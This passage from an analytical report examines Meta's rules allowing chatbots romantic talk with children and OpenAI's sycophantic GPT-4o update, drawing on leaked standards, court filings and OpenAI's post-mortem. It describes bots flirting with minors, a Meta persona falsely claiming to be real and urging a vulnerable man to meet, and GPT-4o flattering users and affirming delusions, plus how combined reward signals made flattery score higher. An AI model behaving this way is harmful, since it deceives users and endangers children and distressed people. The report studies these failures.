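| Violence | Pictures in which someone punches or kicks an adult, even an elderly one | No death or gore | No comment |

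The passages on minors covered young children as well as older teenagers. In one sample prompt, the user gave an age of eight, and the answer marked acceptable admired the child's appearance in romantic language. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the US senator Edward Markey (2025) pointed out that Meta claims to keep children off its platforms, yet its rules repeatedly used them as examples. Meta may have included them because children do lie about their age to get accounts. But if it expected children to talk to the bots, it also knew that the permission would affect them.

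The permission for "false medical information", which featured in many headlines, looks narrower than the phrase suggests. In Reuters' example, the bot could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the claim was false. The same rules barred the bot from giving definitive health advice in phrases such as "I recommend". Judging by Reuters' example, Meta had permitted labelled falsehoods about a person's health, which could hurt that person but are much less dangerous than telling a patient to take the wrong medicine.

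The permissions on race and falsehoods also differ from the one on minors in who initiates the harmful content. A user has to ask for a racist paragraph, but a bot that is allowed to talk romantically to a child can start doing so unprompted, and a child is poorly equipped to notice or object.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that some of the permissions puzzled her, including the one on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. Meta's staff had evidently considered that distinction too, because they decided what the bots could do separately from what users could do. They were more lenient with the bots on romantic talk with children. Horwitz told Hendrix he was fairly confident that an adult who wrote to a child in the terms allowed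 for the bots would be breaking Meta's rules for users. However, users could probably post celebrity pictures that the bots were not allowed to make.

### The sign-off and Meta's three explanations

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had the company's chief ethicist. Approval by that many departments rules out the kind of explanation xAI gave for Grok's South Africa posts, in which one employee changed an instruction without review. It does not prove that every approver read every line. Markey asked Zuckerberg how staff added examples to the document, who had to approve each one, and whether the employees who test the chatbots for weaknesses could consult it. The answers would matter because an example that lawyers and ethicists had discussed would clearly be policy, while one that somebody added without approval after the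 sign-off would be closer to xAI's unapproved instructions.

Meta removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters sent questions in early August 2025. Its explanations for them differed slightly. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the examples and notes were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. Horwitz summarised Meta as saying that senior policy staff had never really intended to authorise the passages. A representative told Engadget that they were hypotheticals rather than actual policy, according to the site's later article *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

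The last of these is the weakest, because all the sample conversations in such a document are hypothetical and are meant to show people how to judge real ones. The article also quotes general statements of what is acceptable, which are rules in the ordinary sense.

Stone could point to another policy to support the claim of an error. He said that Meta's rules for AI characters prohibit content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors, and he conceded that the company had enforced them inconsistently. If that policy was in force, the document may have contradicted it. But the policy prohibits sexual content, while the document allowed romantic and sensual talk but not expressions of sexual desire, so a contractor might well have thought it possible to obey both. That distinction also weakens Meta's account, because whoever wrote that a bot may call a child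 attractive but may not call a child under 13 desirable must have considered what a bot should be able to say to children.

Meta also had an earlier chance to find the passages, in April 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role play with minors and play underage characters in such scenes. If Meta had considered this a fault, it would presumably have checked its own rules on the subject. But the passages were still there in August, when a reporter asked about them.

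The Journal found that the bots went well beyond what Meta's rules permitted. The rules allowed flirting, so that was a policy incident. A bot that described sex to a child was breaking the rules, so Meta can fairly call that part an accident, or at least a failure of enforcement. But Meta made it more likely by permitting romantic conversations, because chat models base their replies on what has already been said, and a romantic conversation can turn sexual one message at a time. The explicit conversations are therefore best treated as a mix of policy and accident.

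### What Meta's staff wrote in 2024

The document records what Meta permitted, but not why or how senior the people who approved it were. The best evidence on both comes from a lawsuit that Raúl Torrez, the attorney general of New Mexico, filed against Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta released its companion chatbots shortly afterwards, in early 2024. It resisted handing over its chatbot records, telling the court in October 2025 that this was "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won that argument at a hearing on 7 November.

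On 26 January 2026, a court filing containing internal emails and messages became public. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a reprint of Reuters' report, describes the main ones in enough detail to show who objected to what.

The earliest objections came from the safety staff. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to make and market romantic AI characters under the age of 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, its head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because such characters sexualise minors. They were objecting to adults romancing a bot that plays a child, which is a separate issue from whether a real teenager should be able to romance a bot. The two are easy to confuse in summaries of the case.

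Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on the first point. In a February message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing relayed Zuckerberg's view that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. According to the message, he also wanted the companions blocked from "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers.

According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg thought that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. He also wanted the company to frame its narrative around choice and "non-censorship".

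In March two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers of the generative AI group had "pushed back stating Mark decision". According to the same exchange, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that people under 18 could use.

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, thought the approach unwise. He worried in an email that teenagers could end up using the companions mainly for sexual interactions. He asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and said a backlash was inevitable.

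The state argued that these messages show that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's advice. Stone replied that the attorney general was "cherry-picking documents" to give a flawed picture. He added that even these documents show Zuckerberg giving instructions that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage AIs for romance.

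Stone is right about those two limits, and some accounts of the filing understate them. His answer does not address the more damaging parts, which are the parental controls and the romance chatbots for teenagers. The complaint about selective quotation is also partly fair, since a plaintiff quotes the messages that help its case. The filing would be less damaging if there were an email in which Zuckerberg later approved parental controls, or in which engineers explained that they needed more time to build them.

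Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages himself. The meeting summary is probably the most reliable, because whoever writes up a meeting with the chief executive has good reason to get his views right. The line about parental controls is weaker evidence, because it is an employee's account of what managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and managers who want to end an argument have an obvious reason to say the decision was his. Still, the two are consistent with each other and with the Wall Street Journal's report in April 2025, before the filing, that Zuckerberg had wanted looser guardrails on the chatbots. A Meta spokesperson denied at the time that the company had overlooked protections for young users.

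None of the messages Reuters quoted mentions the Content Risk Standards, so they do not show that Zuckerberg knew of the passages on children or approved them. But they do make a simple error a less convincing explanation. If staff were building romance chatbots for under-18s in March 2024, the product required a rule allowing romantic conversation with minors. That explains a rule about teenagers much better than it explains the example of the eight-year-old. Quite possibly, Meta meant to permit romance for teenagers and someone then wrote the rule, or chose the example, far too broadly. In that case, calling the whole passage "erroneous" would be misleading, because only part of it was a mistake.

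The messages also show that people at Meta foresaw the harm, which the rules alone do not. Sinha, Davis and Clegg all raised objections, and Clegg predicted the reaction more than a year before it happened. Given these warnings, the flirting was an incident in which the developer chose the behaviour and had reason to expect the harm.

### Did romance serve engagement?

Many critics assume that Meta let its bots flirt to keep people on the app. Horwitz told Hendrix that flirting was "fully baked in" to Meta's digital companions and that, as he understood it, the goal was to keep users engaged. He said it was hard to keep a conversation with one from drifting towards romance without telling it to stop.

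His other article of 14 August shows what this could lead to. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, was cognitively impaired after a stroke and showing signs of dementia. A Meta character called Billie flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, insisted it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to visit it, fell on the way and suffered fatal injuries. By Horwitz's account, only the bot had pushed for physical contact. A bot that only mirrored its users would not have done that, so the romance seems to have come from how Meta built or trained the character.

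That is evidence of design, but the motive is harder to establish. Horwitz said in the same interview that he did not know how digital companions would make much money, and that he thought the industry was trying things quickly to find a profitable use for its models. Meta may have wanted to increase the time people spent with its products, to attract users who would otherwise go to rival companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, or just to see some sign that people wanted the product. Meta's bots have one advantage over those rivals because they appear in an inbox that people already check.

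Evidence from Meta's older products makes engagement the most likely of these motives. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta designed features to maximise the time people, particularly teenagers, spend on its platforms. A diagram in an internal presentation from May 2020 showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. But this evidence concerns notifications, feeds and "like" counts, and some of it dates from years before the chatbots existed. The court also found that the "harmful engagement" on Meta's platforms extends to sexualised conversations with the chatbots. It relied on an expert's testimony that adults and adolescents can misuse the bots in this way, which is a different charge from building romance into the product to hold people's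 attention.

Clegg's email also provides evidence on the question, but it is mixed. It shows that a senior executive expected romantic and sexual chat to be popular with teenagers, which would have interested anyone trying to increase engagement, but also that he treated that popularity as a reason for embarrassment. The only reason the messages attribute to Zuckerberg is free choice for users. He may have believed in it, but the meeting summary presents it as a way to frame the "narrative", which sounds more like a plan for explaining the policy than a reason for adopting it.

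No published Meta document connects the romantic personas to a target for time spent. It is reasonable to infer that they were meant to increase it, given the company's habits, the behaviour of its bots and the lack of a better explanation, but a memo about the companions' goals could still disprove this. The evidence about xAI is closer to direct proof, because xAI instructed one companion in writing to leave users wanting more.

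### What Meta changed for teenagers

After the Reuters article, Meta first promised to keep its chatbots out of simulated sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Markey thought this kind of change inadequate. He had asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether, and asked again in September 2025.

In October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to block particular AI characters, switch off one-to-one chats with all of them, and see what topics their children discussed. They also wrote that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, but not romance. Within about two months of the Reuters article, Meta had publicly adopted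 both the limit on romance that its written rules had lacked and the kind of parental control that Zuckerberg had reportedly turned down in early 2024.

Before those controls arrived, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. The announcement came on 23 January 2026, three days before the New Mexico messages became public. The suspension covers anyone who has given a teenager's date of birth, and people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software classifies as younger. Diallo (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the new characters will again keep to education, sport and hobbies. Meta gave no date for their return.

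Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant, and most of the later changes concern their use of it. In April, Meta introduced a page where parents can see the topics their child has raised with the assistant over the past seven days, such as school or health, but not the conversations, according to its *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). It also announced a council of outside experts to advise on AI for teenagers. In July the company added warnings to parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that on 5 October Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose a stricter setting than the default.

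These tools depend on parents turning supervision on, and a list of topics might not have revealed the conversations that the old rules allowed. A parent who sees "Lifestyle" or "Entertainment" learns little about the bot's tone with their child. The main safeguard is still Meta's standard for the answers themselves. Since October 2025, the standard has been that the assistant should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and over. Meta describes this as a goal, and as a rule for contractors it is much vaguer than the old document, since films for that age group contain plenty of romance.

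A New Mexico court set a firmer limit in August 2026. It ordered Meta to bar users under 18 in the state from romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from prompting the bots to simulate such scenes with a minor, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reported that the judge set no deadline for the changes and that Meta has said it will appeal. Torrez told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that the settlement Meta reached with other states later that month contains no direct ban of this kind. Neither the judgment nor the settlement requires Meta to keep its bots from romancing teenagers in the rest of the country, where the limit depends largely on Meta's own policy.

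The current wording of that policy for the people who train Meta's models is unknown. In August 2025, Meta declined to give Reuters the revised Content Risk Standards, and Stone said the company had not changed the other passages Reuters had asked about.

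## How did OpenAI come to release a sycophantic GPT-4o?

Unlike Meta, whose written rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, OpenAI had rules against what GPT-4o did. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibits sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the Model Spec's explanation that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". After the April 2025 update, GPT-4o did both. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

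In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May 2025 it published a much longer account of how it had trained and tested the update. Willison, who had found the first statement thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage. This account is still the company's own summary, without the weights or test scores that would let outsiders check it.

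### How a new reward signal could favour flattery

OpenAI develops an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining the ones that help. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may give one to an answer that was right or to one that was pleasant to read.

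Users aren't there to rate new answers during training, so developers usually train a second model on past ratings to predict whether people would like an answer, and use its prediction as the score. OpenAI did not describe this step, but if it used the usual method, the second model would have learned to reward anything that tends to go with a thumbs-up, including praise for the user.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what that signal measured. When a training score combines several signals, adding another can reduce the influence of the others even if nobody intends it.

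An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose training scores each answer by a weighted average of just two signals, a main one and user approval, and a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
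|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Honesty |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Honesty |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattery |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattery |

If *w* is the weight of approval, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.375, and the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above that. The answers and their separate scores are the same in every row, and nobody has written an instruction to flatter.

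The example also shows why testing the changes separately might not reveal the problem. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1. Either change alone raises the weight to 0.3, where the honest answer still scores higher, but both together raise it to 0.4, where the flattering answer does. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

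Scoring flattering answers even slightly higher can have a large effect, because reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many answers and makes the higher-scoring kind more likely each time. The change would be more gradual in a real model than in the table, since the point at which flattering answers start to score higher would differ from one question to the next.

The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can explain why GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April, but probably not why it was sycophantic at all. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. If so, user approval influenced the model through those comparisons as well as through the ratings.

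The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as writing that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt had included an instruction to match the user's vibe, and that OpenAI changed this line when it withdrew the update. xAI later blamed a similar instruction, to reflect the tone of a post, for part of Grok's behaviour in July. A chatbot that matches the mood of an elated or paranoid user is likely to end up agreeing with them. But OpenAI's long account mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair, and the company wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that prompts affect a model's answers less than training does. Somebody chose the words of the instruction, so if they mattered much, the incident was closer to a mixed case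 than OpenAI's explanation suggests.

### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the update

OpenAI checked the update in four ways, and only one produced a warning. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a small A/B test, the users who were given the new version seemed to like it. The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model at length to judge how it behaves. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off.

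None of OpenAI's evaluations before launch measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this work part of its launch process. It could easily have found a test for sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

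The A/B test had a different weakness, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly to give answers that users approve of, and users in the test unsurprisingly approved of them. A favourable result showed that this part of the training had worked, but not whether users approved of the answers because they were useful or because they were flattering.

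Later research suggests that people reward flattery even when it is bad for them. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they had been right in a conflict and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. If ChatGPT's users react the same way, a more sycophantic version will tend to win an A/B test because it flatters them. OpenAI did not have this study in April 2025, but it acknowledged in its account that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

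### From the launch to the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It expected users to notice little difference and published few details, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

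Staff monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see it was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. They spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable, so some users may have had the faulty version until Tuesday.

OpenAI responded faster than Meta did over its rules on children or X did over the undressing of strangers, which suggests that OpenAI did not want its chatbot to flatter people so blatantly. The quick response is weaker evidence that OpenAI objected to milder flattery, which drew fewer complaints.

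### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Their account of the training largely matches OpenAI's. They report that teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They also add much about how the company chose this version and what it did afterwards.

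Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. A version that staff later called HH performed best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the share of people returning each day or week had by then become an important measure for his team.

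OpenAI's account gives return visits much less prominence. It lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but attributes the launch to "positive signals" from people who tried the model. Both descriptions can be true, since a return visit is a kind of positive signal. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told the newspaper that OpenAI looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable use of the figure, but people also return to a product that flatters them or that they have come to depend on, and the number of visits doesn't show which reason applies.

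The two accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's wording may be literally accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the team had identified the fault before the launch, and OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" understates what they told their colleagues.

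In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed who had authorised the release as an open question, and the newspaper did not name anyone either. The Slack messages and the record of the launch decision would settle the question, but neither is public.

### The fallback version and the mental health cases

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman admitted on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have restored an older version, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI publicly described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". That was true compared with HH, but many readers will have taken it to mean that the problem was over.

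Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents are among several families suing OpenAI.

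Most of the evidence in these cases concerns GPT-4o in general, not the April update specifically. HH was in use for only a few days, and Raine's conversations about suicide began before its release. The newspaper describes people spending many hours a day with ChatGPT throughout the spring and summer, when GG or a later version was the default.

The number of cases also does not measure how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because journalists found the cases without a comparison group, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but did not establish how many of them the chatbot had made worse. The content of the conversations is stronger evidence, because a chatbot that tells a distressed man his delusion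 is correct has at least failed to help him, whatever first caused the delusion.

OpenAI had some warning before it released HH. In March, Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. The same month, OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

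The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm. These warnings were not specifically about the April update, but they gave the company a reason to take doubts about an overeager version more seriously.

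### Unwanted flattery and a deliberate launch

OpenAI did not choose to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Its written rules prohibited flattery, it withdrew the version within days, and no known document or witness suggests that anyone asked for the behavior. The company wanted a more appealing default personality and had adjusted it to feel "more intuitive and effective", and people who tune a chatbot to be liked might expect some flattery. But flattery this extreme embarrassed the company and annoyed its most vocal users, so it is hard to see why anyone there would have wanted it.

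The launch was a deliberate decision, not a malfunction. OpenAI wrote that it had considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts, released it because of positive signals from users, and made "the wrong call". Whether this decision makes the incident partly a matter of policy is a separate question.

OpenAI had some reason to release the update at the time. The measurements were favourable, the objection was based on testers' impressions, and a company that stopped every launch because some testers disliked the tone would release very little. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback, which sounds like an honest misjudgement.

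The case against releasing the update is stronger. OpenAI says its expert testers are there to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so they should sometimes disagree with the scores. Good scores were therefore a poor reason to set aside their concerns. OpenAI could also have delayed the launch by a few days to write a rough test for flattery, with little other downside.

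Georgetown Law connects the incident to wider cuts in OpenAI's safety work, including the loss of many safety researchers during 2024 and a reported reduction in testing time in April 2025. These cuts may reflect the company's priorities, but they don't explain this failure well, because the launch tests did not track sycophancy and running the same tests for longer would not have changed that.

OpenAI also decided to go back to GG after users had complained about the flattery. Altman's post on X shows that he knew the problem was older than HH. The company was still running GG on 2 May, when it publicly acknowledged that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health. The remaining flattery was unwanted, but OpenAI knowingly accepted it to keep a more capable model.

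### Did later versions flatter less?

OpenAI changed the training itself for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. In the invented example, this would be similar to deducting 0.2 from the flattering answer's total, which would leave it at 0.50, below the honest answer's 0.60, even at equal weights.

In an offline sycophancy test (lower is better), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast model with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and training a model on a sycophancy score can improve the score more than the model's candor.

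*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside study by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, found a smaller but still substantial improvement. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. Research assistants graded every reply for bad behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for good ones, such as disagreeing with the user, and weighted each behaviour by its strength. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

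The conversations were few and deliberately difficult, and the graders agreed only moderately, so the results are not reliable estimates of how often the models behave this way in ordinary use. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, the connection that software developers use, as it did in the chat interface. In their tests, the API version of GPT-5 showed far more bad behaviour than good in August and the reverse in October, under the same name. An outsider who tests a model once through the API may therefore learn little about how it behaves for ChatGPT's users.

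Some users found GPT-5 cold, and within weeks OpenAI made it warmer. According to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, the company would add small touches such as "Good question", and internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. On 3 October OpenAI released an update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, for conversations with people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80%.

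OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for August's new default models, includes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but no separate test for sycophancy. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol followed policy in 90.1% of its replies about self-harm, compared with 96.7% for its predecessor, while the differences on the other two subjects were not statistically significant. OpenAI did not see the self-harm decline in trials with real users, and it released the model.

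Flattery is also common in other developers' models. Lee reports that people endorsed users' behaviour 39% of the time, and that the 11 models in the *Science* study, from several developers, did so 49 percentage points more often. The Russian magazine TechInsider describes another Stanford study, in which nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappeared within about 16 months of being first described, but the tendency to agree with users grew. In 2026, a reporter's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested that ChatGPT had become less sycophantic, though some people complained that it was as bad as ever. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

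### Growth targets and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI still needed more users while it was making the chatbot less flattering. In October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four people with access to the message, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

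Such a target does not show that OpenAI wanted sycophancy, because better answers or faster software could also attract people. But Turley's complaint was about the safer chatbot's appeal, and making it warmer is an obvious way to increase that. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to put ChatGPT ahead of side projects such as the video generator Sora. In his memo he called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. OpenAI had described the aim of the April update in almost the same words. By then it also had a sycophancy score to weigh against those signals, so the risk was probably smaller, but OpenAI has not made public how it weighted the two.

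OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after protests. That month Willison quoted OpenAI's admission that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". In late October Altman said that some users really loved GPT-4o, but that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

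On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that another reason was the model's potential for harm, which officials had described in internal meetings as difficult to contain. The reasons are compatible, but OpenAI's public notice did not mention the potential for harm.

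More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. The same tendency to mirror and encourage people seems to lie behind both his attachment to the model and the delusions it fed in others, which helps explain why OpenAI found it so hard to remove only the harmful part. After removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI still offered it to developers through the API, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, which was updated after the retirement.

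## How can an outsider tell which kind of incident it was?

An incident is fairly easy to classify when a written rule covers the behavior, as with the flirting that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots and the flattery that GPT-4o's rules forbade. Most incidents have no such rule, so outsiders have to rely on clues such as who approved a feature, who objected to it and how the company fixed it.

A clue is useful only if it appears much more often after one kind of incident than after the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers fix the problem within days after 90% of accidents and after 60% of the policy incidents that reach the newspapers. Someone who started with even odds and then learned of a quick fix should put the odds at only 3 to 2 in favour of an accident. Several popular clues are about this weak.

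### Instructions and rules

An instruction that describes the behaviour is the best evidence of policy if it was in force at the time and reached the model. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour stops when the instruction is removed. Outsiders can sometimes test this themselves, as The New York Times did when it asked Grok the same political questions under prompts from different dates. This works only if the prompt is public and the model behaves the same way in the test as in the product, which GPT-4o did not.

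A company's rule against the behaviour suggests an accident, but it isn't strong evidence, because companies can publish a rule and then fail to enforce it, or reward the opposite in training. Meta, for example, had a policy against sexualised role play between adults and minors while its contractors worked from a document that permitted romance with children.

An outsider who finds no instruction for or against the behavior learns very little, because a manager who wants something embarrassing may prefer not to write it down.

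### Approval and warnings

A sentence written by one employee becomes the company's choice when people with authority approve it, so it matters exactly what they approved. Somebody at OpenAI approved the release of the April 2025 update, but no known evidence shows that anyone approved flattery. At Meta, the lawyers and the chief ethicist approved the document that contained the rule.

Warnings show that the developer could foresee the harm, but not that it chose the behaviour. They also look more impressive after an incident than they did at the time. In a company with thousands of employees, someone has probably objected to almost every launch, and journalists and lawyers look for the objection that turned out to be right. A specific warning from someone whose job is to give such warnings, like the one from Meta's head of child safety policy, is much stronger evidence than a tester's feeling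 that a model is slightly off.

A warning can still help classify an incident in one case, when managers learn that a product is doing something harmful, could easily stop it, and carry on. Continuing is then a decision. This is the main reason to treat Grok's bikini pictures as policy, even though no published rule allowed them.

### The repair

Outsiders can usually see at least part of the repair, which is some evidence of where the behaviour came from. If the company deletes a rule and the behaviour stops, the rule was probably a cause. If the company has to retrain the model, the behaviour came from its training.

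Developers often patch a training fault by adding a line to the system prompt, because that takes minutes and retraining takes weeks. OpenAI did this on the Sunday night before it withdrew its GPT-4o update, and xAI did it when Grok 4 kept looking up Musk's opinions. An outsider should therefore check whether the company removed an instruction or added one. Removing a permission suggests that it had been policy, while adding a prohibition suggests that the behaviour had surprised someone, or at least that the company had not thought to forbid it. It also helps to check the prompt again a month later, since xAI restored the line about politically incorrect claims within days.

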